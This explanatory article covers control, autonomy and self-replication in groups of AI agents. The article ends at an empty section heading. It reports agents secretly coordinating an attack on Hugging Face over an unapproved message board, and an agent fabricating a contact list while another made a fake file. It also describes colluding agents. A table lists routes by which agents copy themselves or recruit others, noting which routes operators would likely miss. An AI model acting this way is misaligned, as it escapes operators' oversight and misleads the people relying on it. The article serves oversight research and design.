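# Autonomy, self-replication and control in systems of many AI agents

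## Agents, copies and control

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so it can use tools and work through a task in many steps. Developers now run agents in groups. One agent can divide a job and start others to do the parts, and agents that are already running can change what other agents do. Such groups have translated large programs from one programming language to another in days or weeks. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A group's behaviour depends on how much its agents decide for themselves, how fast their number grows, and how well the people responsible can watch and stop them. A change in any one of these factors tends to change the others.

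### A coding agent and its helpers

A language model is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they sit in files that a computer can copy like any others. The model alone only produces text, and *Inference after coding agents* (2026) notes that it retains no context from one run to the next. The harness is the software that turns the model into an agent. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, which is the harness around the model Claude.

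*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the loop as repeated planning, acting and observing. The harness sends the model a goal and a list of tools. The model replies with an action, such as "run the tests". The harness carries it out, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again. The harness can also hold an action until a person approves it.

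*How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, an engineer at Anthropic, used many agents to move Bun, a widely used tool for JavaScript programmers, from the programming language Zig to another, Rust. The program had 1,448 files, more than one agent can usefully keep in its context, the text that a model takes in at one time. A script divided the waiting files into batches, and agents translated them. Two reviewing agents looked for faults in each translation, and another agent settled their disagreements. The group produced a million lines of code in under two weeks, for about $165,000 at list prices. All of Bun's existing tests passed before the new code went in. Nineteen regressions, places where something that used to work no longer did, came to light afterwards, and the team has fixed them.

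Each translator or reviewer in such a job is an instance, one running copy of an agent. The harness can start an instance without copying the weights, by opening another conversation with a model already running on the developer's servers. Hundreds of instances can share the same weights but differ in what they have read and been told to do. An agent that divides and assigns the work is an orchestrator, and the agents it starts are its subagents. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, each subagent in Claude Code has its own context, tools and permissions, and returns only a summary. This leaves room in the orchestrator's context, but it also means that a person following the work through the orchestrator reads summaries of it.

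### Measuring autonomy, replication and control

Autonomy is how much an agent decides and does without a person's approval. One way to measure it is the share of actions that nobody approved beforehand. If a translating agent takes 200 actions and a person approves 50 of them, the share is 75%. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports a related measure, how often users let Claude Code run without any manual approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions they did so more than 40% of the time.

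An agent's capability is what it could accomplish if people let it, which is different from its autonomy. Turning off the approval prompt gives an agent more autonomy but doesn't make it more capable. Anthropic found that between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth, though one would expect jumps at each new model release if capability alone set the pace. Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than users gave them. People can also give an agent more autonomy than it can handle, for example by granting a poor agent every permission on the machine.

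Replication is the creation of a working agent that can itself help create more. It is measured by the offspring mean, *m*, the average number of new agents that one agent creates in its lifetime. Creating agents that cannot start others is only delegation. For example, Mike Krieger of Anthropic used twelve subagents for the main stage of a translation from Python to TypeScript. If twelve such subagents cannot start agents of their own, the group stops growing at thirteen, including the orchestrator. Once subagents can start agents, the size of the group no longer depends on the first agent alone.

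OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, lets agents create child agents only down to a set depth, and by default allows each agent five active children. With three levels below the first agent, there can be 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 descendants at once. Limiting the number of children per agent does little to limit the size of the group unless the system also limits the depth or the total number of agents.

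Control is the ability of the responsible people to observe, limit, correct and stop agents. Part of it fits into one number. Let *N* be the number of active agents and *S*(*t*) the number that people can both see and stop within a time *t*. The share under control is then

*C*(*t*) = *S*(*t*) / *N*.

If 200 agents are running and an operator can find and halt 180 of them within a minute, *C* at one minute is 90%. *N* is difficult to establish because it has to include agents missing from the operator's own list, so somebody must count them by other means, such as the model provider's records or the computing bill. Reid and colleagues describe how such agents arise when someone shuts down an orchestrator and its subagents carry on with nobody watching. The measure includes the time *t* because agents may keep running after they are told to stop. In Claude Code, a run that the user has stopped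 stays on the screen as long as any of its agents' processes are still running, and the user can send the stop signal again.

People can give an agent more autonomy and still keep control of it. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users of Claude Code approved fewer actions in advance than new users but interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5%. They had moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. This is a reasonable way to supervise one agent, but it becomes harder with a hundred.

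### How the three affect one another

A system with more autonomy can add agents without a person deciding on each addition. For example, Claude Code has a setting called "ultracode" that lets the model decide when a task warrants a workflow of many subagents. Under this setting, Anthropic also drops some of the checks that otherwise come before large runs. The user decides only once, when turning the setting on.

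Supervision gets harder as the number of agents grows. If each translating agent asks for approval ten times an hour and a careful person needs one minute to judge a request, twelve agents create two hours of judging every hour, and a hundred create almost seventeen. Reid and colleagues call the result oversight saturation. Reviewers start to trust the output because it is usually right, get tired, approve requests by reflex, and may eventually lose the skill to judge them. Mitch Ashley, an industry analyst quoted in *Claude Code's Dynamic Workflows Take on the Tasks That Were Too Big*, makes the same point about jobs with hundreds of subagents, where "change outpaces what a team can review by hand".

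Weaker supervision leaves agents with more autonomy. Sometimes people choose this openly. Anthropic, for example, advises users who want no prompts during a long workflow to permit the necessary tools before it starts. It can also happen without anyone choosing it. When a tired reviewer approves a request unread, the log records an approval but the agent has in effect made the decision, so the measured share of unapproved actions is too low. Agents with more autonomy in practice can start still more agents, which weakens supervision further.

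The evidence for this loop is piecemeal. Anthropic's figures are consistent with the last two steps. Across its programming interface, people had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that the harder tasks may come from experienced users, who grant more freedom anyway. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations, and they do not follow one group of agents through the whole loop.

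In the Bun translation, human work grew far more slowly than the number of agents because a compiler and a large set of tests did the routine checking. People spent most of their effort at the start, on a book of rules for the translators. When reviewers kept finding the same mistake, the fix was to add a rule and translate the affected files again. This approach depended on the job having an objective test of success, and even then nineteen faults went undetected. Reid and colleagues name law and long-range planning as fields that lack quick tests of this kind.

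### Why safe agents can make an unsafe group

Supervising agents one at a time can also miss failures that arise between agents, and better tools for reviewers would not fix this. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort these failures by what the agents are trying to achieve and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. Either rule works when everybody follows it. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The experiment was small and designed to produce a clash, so it shows that such failures are possible but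 gives little evidence of how common they are. Two agents translating a program could similarly adopt different but equally sensible conventions for reporting an error, so that each file passes its own tests but the program fails when the files interact.

Conflict arises when agents have different goals that partly overlap. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, for any outcome in such a setting that could have been better for some agent without being worse for any other. Two agents that serve different teams and crowd each other off a shared test server are in conflict in this sense, even if each is doing what its own team asked. Hammond and colleagues cite GovSim, a set of simulations in which language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

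Agents collude when they cooperate in ways that people did not want. A reviewing agent is useful because it objects, so a translator and reviewer that came to accept each other's shortcuts would defeat the purpose of having both. The best evidence of collusion comes from simpler software. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. Programmers do not have to design this outcome, because algorithms can learn that keeping prices high is profitable.

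Copies can also fail together without cooperating. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Copies of a single model have even more in common than different models do, so approvals from three copies should count for much less than three independent opinions.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as agents get better at communicating, but conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable, because those problems come from the agents' goals. Testing one agent alone will miss all three problems. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend testing agents as a group in a closed environment over many rounds of interaction, starting with a few agents and adding more as confidence grows.

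### Origins

Researchers had studied groups of cooperating programs for decades before language models. The field of distributed artificial intelligence took shape around 1980. In one of its early designs, the contract net protocol, a program announced a task, other programs bid for it, and the announcing program awarded the contract. An orchestrator does something similar today, but it assigns work in ordinary language, and the recipient has much more room to interpret it.

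In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked what a machine would need to build another as complex as itself. His design combined a constructor, a copying device and a written description of the whole machine. The constructor follows the description to build a new machine, and the copying device then duplicates the description and puts the copy inside. Without this copy, the new machine would work but could not build another like itself, much like a subagent that cannot start other agents.

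Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, made controlling replication a practical problem. John Shoch and Jon Hupp at Xerox wrote worms that spread a calculation over idle computers in their laboratory, and reported in 1982 that one had malfunctioned overnight and crashed machines around the building. They stopped it by sending a message, prepared in advance, that halted every worm on the network. In 1988 a worm written by the student Robert Morris multiplied much faster than he had intended and disabled thousands of computers on the early internet.

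Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, applied the idea of self-replication to language models. They defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as the ability to make money, to turn money or other resources into computing power, to install one's own weights and software on new systems, and to change strategy when one fails. Meeting this definition takes much more than starting a subagent. It does not require an agent to steal its own weights, because the researchers wanted a threshold that would still be meaningful if the weights had leaked. They tested four agents, built on versions of GPT-4 and Claude, on twelve tasks that they considered easier than replication itself. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. Three of the four could delegate to subagents, but one of those three, in a mock fraud against a consenting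 volunteer, researched a different person with the same name.

Kinniment and colleagues judged these agents far from able to replicate on their own, but warned that the tests could not rule out that ability in the next generation of models. The ability mattered to them because, if a system can multiply outside human control, an estimate of the harm it might do has to allow for years of running time and thousands or millions of copies.

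## How people hand decisions to a tree of agents

Most groups of agents start when a person sends one request to an orchestrator. The orchestrator divides the work among subagents, which in some systems divide it further, so the group forms a tree with the orchestrator at the root. Each time an agent delegates work, it makes decisions that the person might otherwise have made, such as how to word a task or which tools a subagent gets.

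### What each agent passes on

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to find and fix a fault that sometimes stops customers from logging in to a web shop. Earlier in the conversation, the developer mentioned that nobody should touch the payment code before Friday. The orchestrator has the whole conversation in its context, so it has both the goal and the warning. It also has the permissions the developer set and access to the services the developer connected, such as the account that stores the shop's code.

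The orchestrator starts a subagent to examine the login code. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a subagent normally begins with a new conversation, and the orchestrator can give it only the text of its instructions. The harness adds the tool definitions and, in most cases, a file of standing rules for the project. The subagent therefore receives the warning about the payment code only if the instructions repeat it. Two built-in subagents, for searching and planning, start without the standing rules, and Anthropic advises users to restate any rule that such a subagent must follow. Unlike other subagents, a fork starts with a copy of the orchestrator's whole conversation.

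If the subagent starts its own helper, the same loss can happen again, and this time the agent writing the instructions has never had the developer's words in its context.

Permissions are passed down more reliably than goals, because the harness copies them while a model has to write each task afresh. If the developer has turned off permission prompts in the main conversation, every subagent in Claude Code runs without prompts too, and the harness ignores a stricter mode in the subagent's own definition. Similarly, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*, a new subagent in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, gets the permission choices that the user made during the session, even if its own file sets different defaults. An agent three levels down can therefore have every permission the developer granted without having received the warnings that went with them. Withholding tools is a more dependable restriction,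 because a subagent with no tool for editing files or running commands cannot change the payment code, whatever its instructions leave out.

Agents send requests for approval back up to the person. When a background subagent in Claude Code needs permission, the prompt appears in the main session with the subagent's name. If the developer grants permission for the rest of the session, Claude Code applies it to the whole session, so it also changes what the other agents may do. In Codex, if nobody is available to ask, the action fails and the parent agent receives the error.

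Services use credentials (keys and logins) to identify who is acting. A subagent in Claude Code can use an outside service through the session's open connection, and the service may then be unable to tell which agent acted. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each instance its own identity, tied to a named owner, and narrowing its authority at every step. The subagent in the example would get permission only to read the login code. If the developer withdraws a permission halfway through, the change also has to reach agents that are already running.

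The orchestrator may shorten the subagent's summary further before the developer reads it. Claude Code labels the summary as the subagent's words that do not carry the user's authority, so a subagent's claim that the user approved something does not count as approval.

A handoff can fail even when an agent passes the request on accurately. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company's assistant for a flight to a conference in Sydney but doesn't give a departure city or class of travel. The assistant passes the request on faithfully to a booking agent, which fills the gaps with its usual assumptions and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. A form with required fields would have shown that both details were missing, and the booking agent could have asked for them. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems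 came from miscoordination between agents.

### Two ways to grade autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement. Their five levels take their names from the role left to the user:

1. Operator: the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
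2. Collaborator: both plan and do parts of the work, and the user can take over at any time.
3. Consultant: the agent leads and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences. The user can request changes but may have no way to take over.
4. Approver: the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or similar, or reaches an action that requires consent.
5. Observer: the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

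Such scales are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses these five levels to grade risk, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled undersea work. Some recent scales tie autonomy to capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes one, by Morris and colleagues, in which higher levels of autonomy become possible as general capability advances. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy and capability separately.

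In these levels, the "user" is whoever makes the request, which can be another agent. A level therefore describes one link in the tree. The developer might act as a consultant to the orchestrator (level 3), while the orchestrator only observes its subagents. Calling the whole system level 3 would then be misleading, because advising on the overall plan gives the developer no say over what the subagents do.

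The levels are also a poor guide to how carefully people perform their roles. Feng and colleagues list rubber-stamping as an open problem at level 4, and they point out that an agent that needs only one easy approval to earn money by itself is about as risky as one that needs none. To measure an agent's level, they propose running it on a set of tasks without help, then adding help in stages until it passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level. The measured level therefore depends on the agent's capability as well as its design. For example, an agent that is built to consult its user but could pass alone would score as level 5, even though it operates at level 3 in actual use.

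*Balancing Autonomy and Alignment* (Händler, 2023) defines autonomy differently, as independence from the rules that a system's designers wrote. It distinguishes three levels: static agents follow fixed procedures, adaptive agents adjust within a given framework, and self-organising agents work out the procedure themselves. The paper uses "alignment" to mean how far users can adjust the system, whereas in AI safety the word usually means that a system's behaviour fits human intentions or values. Users may be unable to adjust the system, able to set preferences before a run, or able to correct it during one.

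The two scales give nine combinations, and a system can be high on both. Händler applies the scales separately to twelve aspects of a system's design, such as how it divides a goal. So a system can be self-organising in how it splits the work but static in which kinds of agent it may use.

The Bun translation shows how the two approaches can give different ratings to the same system. A script handed out the files, so the division of work was static on Händler's scale. But people did not approve each translated file, which puts the individual translators near the top of Feng and colleagues' scale. Both facts matter for control, because people could predict who would do what but did not check most of the work themselves.

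### Central, hierarchical and peer-to-peer groups

In a central arrangement, one orchestrator assigns all the work and its subagents cannot start other agents, whereas in a hierarchy they can. In a peer-to-peer group, agents exchange messages or share files without a superior. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) includes an orchestrator with specialised delegates and a collaborative swarm among its standard settings. The table covers only what the agents themselves can see and do. In any of the three arrangements, the harness can also keep a full log and block actions.

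| Arrangement | Who can see a message | Who can refuse an action | Where a failure stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | The orchestrator sees every report | The orchestrator, or the subagent given the task | At the orchestrator, if it checks; its own errors reach everyone |
| Hierarchical | Each parent sees its children's reports; the root sees summaries of summaries | Any agent between the root and the action | At the first parent that checks; an error above a branch reaches the whole branch |
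| Peer-to-peer | The sender and recipient, or every agent that reads a shared space | Each recipient, for itself only | At no fixed point |

The weak point of a centrally coordinated group is its plan. Reid and colleagues cite Barrak's experiment with three agents, a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed plan at the first step best predicted failure. The later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received.

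In a hierarchy of agents, a person has to look for the details. In an interactive Claude Code session, only the top-level subagent's summary comes back to the user. The terminal shows the tree, and the user can open any agent in it. Checking them this way is practical for ten agents but much less so for several hundred.

Agents can refuse requests from their peers, but models are poor at doing so. Reid and colleagues describe the "confused deputy", an old problem in computer security in which an agent without permission for an action asks a second agent that has it, and the second agent treats the request as authorised. Language models are prone to this because developers generally do not train them to question the authority behind an instruction. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) proposes that agents only suggest actions, and that a separate layer authorises or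 refuses each one. The design is conceptual and has no measured results yet.

The AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and files, shows how a mistake can persist among peers. Reid and colleagues report that in mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to look the list up, created an empty file with a fitting name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Having models from different companies in the group was not enough on its own to stop the error.

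### The arithmetic of approval

Whatever the arrangement, requests for approval tend to end up in front of the same few people. If *A* agents each take *r* consequential actions an hour, and a person needs *s* seconds to judge one, the number of people required is

*P* = *A* × *r* × *s* / 3,600.

If a hundred agents each take 30 actions an hour that need a person's decision, people must make 3,000 decisions an hour. At 20 seconds each, that is 60,000 seconds of work, enough to occupy about 17 people working without a break. Twenty seconds is also very little time to understand an action when the background to it is in another agent's context.

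Reviewing a random 2% brings this down to 60 decisions, which take 20 minutes, or a third of one person's time. However, any single harmful action then has a 98% chance of escaping review. Sampling works better on repeated faults, because the chance of seeing at least one of *k* occurrences is 1 − 0.98^*k*. That chance passes one half at 35 occurrences and reaches about 90% at 114. Sampling is therefore useful when copies of one model keep making the same mistake, but it does little to catch one agent deleting a customer database once.

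Reid and colleagues therefore suggest sorting actions by risk, so that software handles the minor, reversible ones and people judge those that are serious, unusual or irreversible. If only 2% of actions need human review, the same third of one person's time is enough to review them all. This approach depends on sorting actions correctly, and Feng and colleagues warn that agents may not reliably recognise which ones are consequential. An agent that sorts its own actions also decides which of them a person sees. Reid and colleagues recommend adding known-bad requests to the review queue to measure how many the reviewers catch.

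These figures assume that the number of agents stays at a hundred. If every agent starts four subagents, down to five levels below the root, the tree contains

1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 agents.

Three quarters of the agents are on the bottom level. If all the agents were active at the same rate as before, approving everything would take about 228 people, and checking a 2% sample would take between four and five. The root would still deal directly with only four agents, so the group might look small from the top.

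Instructions also pass through more handoffs. Suppose each handoff has a 95% chance of preserving the warning about the payment code, a figure chosen only for illustration. The chance that the warning survives five handoffs is 0.95^5, or about 77%, so on average about 232 of the 1,024 agents at the bottom would work without it. If a single handoff at the top lost the warning, a quarter of the tree, or 341 agents, would not receive it.

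Default settings differ in whether they allow such a tree. Codex's defaults allow one level of subagents and six open threads. Claude Code allows three levels and normally 20 subagents at a time, with no limit on the total started in a session. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* gives a default depth of five. With five active children per agent, that depth would allow 3,905 descendants, but OpenClaw also limits how many run at once.

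### Whether these agents are really autonomous

In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) argue that much of this hardly counts as a "multi-agent system". In the older research field, an agent responds to its surroundings, takes initiative, and negotiates or competes with other agents. La Malfa and colleagues accept that language models have the first two abilities but deny that most have the third, because developers train them one at a time to answer users, and an orchestrator or a fixed workflow then makes them cooperate. They argue that some of these systems are closer to ensembles, which run many independent attempts and combine the results.

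They also found few signs of asynchrony, where agents work at their own pace without waiting for a turn. Only 22 works in a literature of more than 1,400 articles dealt with it explicitly. They acknowledge the opposing view, which they associate with the large developers, that a simple orchestrator is enough and models need no special training in social behaviour.

If the objection holds, it is reassuring for control, because when a script assigns every task, people can read it to learn how many agents will run and what each will do. Much of industry still works this way. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they rarely found groups of agents designed to coordinate, and in many staged systems only one agent was active at a time. Coding agents were the main exception.

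Parts of the objection are now out of date for those coding agents. Claude Code's subagents now run asynchronously by default, in the background while the orchestrator carries on. The decision to delegate is also moving from people to models. Codex used to start subagents only when a user asked for them. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a newer "proactive" mode in which Codex may start them unasked, within the same limits on depth and number. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 5 delegates more readily than earlier models. Claude Code's standard instructions now tell that model not to start subagents unless asked, so the harness is restricting the delegation rather than causing it. Anthropic also recommends firm limits, because the instruction only steers the model.

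Training probably contributes to agents' use of subagents. Reid and colleagues credit much of agents' recent progress to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for success on tasks that software can check. This improves planning and tool use, and starting a subagent is a form of tool use. But a model can learn when a subagent is worthwhile without learning to model what the subagent knows, and La Malfa and colleagues want training in which agents cooperate and compete with one another. By their standard, a subagent that receives one task, reports once and stops has little social interaction. It may still have considerable autonomy in the sense that matters for oversight, because it can take hundreds of actions that no person approves.

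## Ways an agent can add another agent

The most common way for an agent to add another is to start a subagent. The subagent works inside a session that a person opened, uses a model account that somebody already pays for, and usually stops once it has reported back. An agent that can use a cloud account, install software or message other agents has more ways to add agents to a group, and some of them are much less visible to the operator.

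The ways differ in what the new agent gets from the old one. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) lists model weights, code, instructions and saved working notes among the things a successor can inherit. Credentials also matter, because an agent that cannot log in to anything can do little. In the table, "operator" means the person or company running the agent that adds the new one.

| Route | What passes to the new agent | What it needs to keep running | Would the operator notice? |
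|---|---|---|---|
| Start a permitted subagent | Instructions and permissions, sometimes the whole conversation; no weights | The parent's session and model account | Yes, in the session and on the bill |
| Scale up a deployment | Code, instructions and credentials; weights too if the operator hosts the model | Room on the operator's servers | Usually, but it looks like normal growth |
| Run its harness on a model account | Small text files and a login | A server, model calls and money | Only if the operator's own accounts pay |
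| Install an open-weight model on other computers | A public model's weights, a harness, instructions | Enough memory and computing power | Perhaps during installation, hardly afterwards |
| Copy its own weights elsewhere | Weights, harness, instructions | The same; data-centre hardware for the largest models | Probably, if the model is large and someone monitors transfers |
| Recruit running agents | Messages, notes and files | Nothing new, because each recruit has its own model and budget | Not by counting agents, only by watching what they send |

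An agent can add another agent by the same method with or without the operator's permission. Cadotte gives the example of a coding agent that has permission to copy itself so that several copies can share a large job. The copies start with the instructions and notes of the agent that made them, and they can rewrite both. If a few copies start new agents outside the approved environment, those agents are unauthorised copies, even if their files exactly match those of the permitted copies.

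### On the operator's own systems

Suppose a company runs two copies of a customer-service agent and gives a managing agent the job of keeping up with demand. When the queue grows, the managing agent has the company's servers start more copies from a stored package that holds the code, standing instructions and credentials. If the company hosts the model itself, another machine may also have to load the weights.

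All of this leaves records, but they look the same whether or not the managing agent has kept to its limits. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses this kind of work to study replication. In one scenario, agents balance the load on a service, and in another, an automatic process keeps shutting services down to reclaim resources. One risk the paper describes is an agent that disregards a quota. If the quota is ten copies, the eleventh has the same kind of log entry as the tenth, so the operator will notice the excess only if a person or program compares the total with the quota.

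### From kilobytes to terabytes

An agent that uses a hosted model can copy itself without copying the model's weights. According to *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the risk that such agents will spread, the files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another total about 50 kilobytes. Anyone can download the rest of the software. In a harmless example from the essay, a user asks her agent to copy itself and goes to bed. The agent rents a server through her hosting account, installs OpenClaw, copies its files to the server and starts the new instance.

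She would find the server on her next bill. If the copy used a free hosting service, or money that the agent had raised itself, she might not find it. The hosting company, the model provider and any payment firm could still detect the copy. But to the host it would look like any other web application that calls a language model, and the copy could switch to another model provider. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) also considers agents that run on stolen access keys. The charges then go to the owner of the key, who has more reason to notice than the operator of the original agent.

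This kind of copy still depends on a model that runs on a provider's server. If the provider shuts the server down, both the original and the copy stop, as Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*.

Installing an open-weight model removes that dependence. It is also the only way for some agents to produce a self-contained successor. Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers, so an agent built on one cannot pass on its own weights. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested such agents in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. The agents installed Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, together with a harness. The successor then runs on a different model from its creator and may be much less capable.

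The weights can come from the creator's machine or from a public website (Zhou and Freeman, 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*). If they come from a website, the large download may never cross the operator's network. After installation, the owner of the new computer is better placed to notice the agent than the operator of the old one. The new computer need not be powerful. The Anthropic researchers reportedly split a model of 26 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights) across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each, on which it ran slowly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). Agents on weak machines can also send their questions to a model on a stronger one, as they did in an isolated test network (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Enable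 Adaptive Computer Worms*).

An agent that already runs on an open-weight model can copy its own weights with about as much work as installing any other model. Copying a leading commercial model is harder, partly because of its size. The essay on OpenClaw agents estimates that a model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about a terabyte, 20 million times as much as the 50 kilobytes of OpenClaw files. Over a slow home connection of 10 megabits a second, the model would take about nine days to upload and the OpenClaw files less than a tenth of a second.

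Nolan reports that some frontier models may have more than 5 trillion parameters, which would make them ten times larger again. A developer that monitors outgoing traffic has a fair chance of detecting a transfer of that size, and some developers have added safeguards against such transfers. Even a successful copy would need to run in a data centre, whose owner could find it and switch it off.

### Recruiting agents that are already running

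An agent can enlarge a group by recruiting existing agents instead of creating new ones. The recruits already have a model, a harness and somebody paying for both, so the recruiter may only need to send them a message.

The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by staff of two AI safety organisations after six days at OpenAI, describes agents that coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message board that nobody had approved. OpenAI had started these agents to work independently, but about 1,200 of them found one another on the board, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). The agent that created the board later ran low on its computing budget and handed its accumulated work to a successor with a larger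 one, so the work could continue without anyone copying a model.

OpenAI had started every agent in the group itself, so a count of running agents would not have revealed the group. The evidence was in the network traffic. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that responders traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board. The on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI therefore knew about the message board weeks before the attack, but this did not prevent the attack.

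### What counts as an addition

To measure how fast a population of agents grows, Crawley and Tanaka count "units". A unit is an active AI system that takes part in the population and can contribute to later attempts to enlarge it. It includes the model, memory, tools and computing budget it needs to do so. Machines, processes and individual calls to a model are not units. Copying weights, acquiring computing power or restarting a system elsewhere adds a unit only if it results in an additional active system that can help to add more. An orchestrator and its internal subagents are one unit when they act as one system.

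The rule is adapted from research on botnets (networks of hijacked computers), which distinguishes a computer that an attacker has only broken into from one that has joined the network. It suits a theory of growth because only members that can help bring in others make the population grow faster. The rule counts recruits as additions, but the offspring mean *m* excludes them because it covers only agents that another agent created.

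Here is how the rule applies to three cases:

- **A coding team's helpers.** An orchestrator starts twelve subagents to translate a program, collects their work and closes them. The population is one unit throughout. If a subagent started an agent that carried on independently and could start others, there would be two.
- **A service that goes from two copies to ten.** If the copies only answer customers and a separate agent does the scaling, the eight new copies add no units, because none of them can help to start another. If each copy is an independent agent that can order more copies when it is busy, the population grows from two to ten. The operator can tell which case applies by checking who has permission to scale the service.
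- **A model file left on a server.** It adds nothing, however capable the model is. It becomes a unit only if somebody or something starts it with a harness and the tools to help add more agents.

Other researchers use different criteria. Pan and colleagues require a running copy with the same functions as the original, able to survive if the original stops. They mainly tested models they could run locally, because a copy that relies on a provider's server is not fully separate. The OpenClaw copy made overnight does not meet that standard, though Crawley and Tanaka would count it. Air and colleagues counted a replication as successful once the new model answered requests, and judged separately whether it could make another copy. The same installation can therefore count as a successful replication in one study but not as an added agent in another, so success rates from different studies are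 not directly comparable.

Treating an orchestrator and its subagents as one unit is the most debatable part of the rule. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026), a study of how to contain systems whose connections change, takes the opposite approach to subagents with the same tools as their parent. It describes an agent that can start such a subagent as one that "does not merely persist; it reproduces". Which count is better depends on its purpose. A model of growth may treat a tree of 1,365 agents as a single unit if they all work for one orchestrator and stop when it stops. But a supervisor still has to watch all 1,365, since any of them could delete a database, so the share under control, *C*, has to count each of them.

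The number of units can also change without anyone starting an agent. If an orchestrator stops and its subagents carry on separately, each subagent that can help start more agents becomes a unit of its own.

### Copying once and sustaining a population

Crawley and Tanaka stress that adding an agent does not by itself establish a self-sustaining population, because agents also drop out. They use up their computing budgets, lose access to resources, or are detected and shut down. A new agent may last only an hour, and a population grows only while additions outpace losses.

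*RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, divides autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, installing them on new computers, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping access while evading human control. An agent that has a computer available can copy itself using only the first two. Without the other two, the copy will stop when its resources run out or somebody removes it.

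Money limits how long copied agents can run. Suppose a copied OpenClaw agent starts with $60 of credit and spends $4 a day on its server and model calls. It can run for 15 days. If it gives $20 each to two successors on the first day and keeps $20, each of the three agents can run for five days. However they divide the money, their total running time is 15 days. To keep their number steady, each agent must on average produce one successor and find another $60 to fund it. If the hosting company removes copies after three days, each agent has only three days to do both.

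Agents on the operator's own systems avoid this problem because the operator pays, but they stop when the operator stops paying. Recruits bring their own budgets, so a group can outlast any one member as long as somebody keeps starting agents it can recruit. On hijacked computers, the owners pay for the electricity and hardware. Guan and colleagues estimate that each new machine costs the attacker nothing extra, so the main limit is removal. Zhou and Freeman expect that a population on cheap household devices would grow slowly, doubling over days, but could not be shut off from a central point.

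Removal has to be thorough to work. In 2021, police forces from eight countries seized servers and made arrests to stop Emotet, a malicious program that did not use a language model, but it was spreading again within a year. Reid and colleagues use the term "rogue replication" for a population of agents that obtains its own computing power, evades shutdown and keeps running after its intended task has ended. They warn that no single party would have the authority to shut down the whole population.

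A population of unauthorised copies can also persist without being able to sustain itself. In Cadotte's example, monitoring removes unauthorised copies so quickly that each leaves fewer than one successor on average, so every unauthorised lineage eventually dies out. The total number of unauthorised copies can still rise if the authorised population keeps growing and a small fraction of its members keep producing them.

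## What tests show about agents copying themselves

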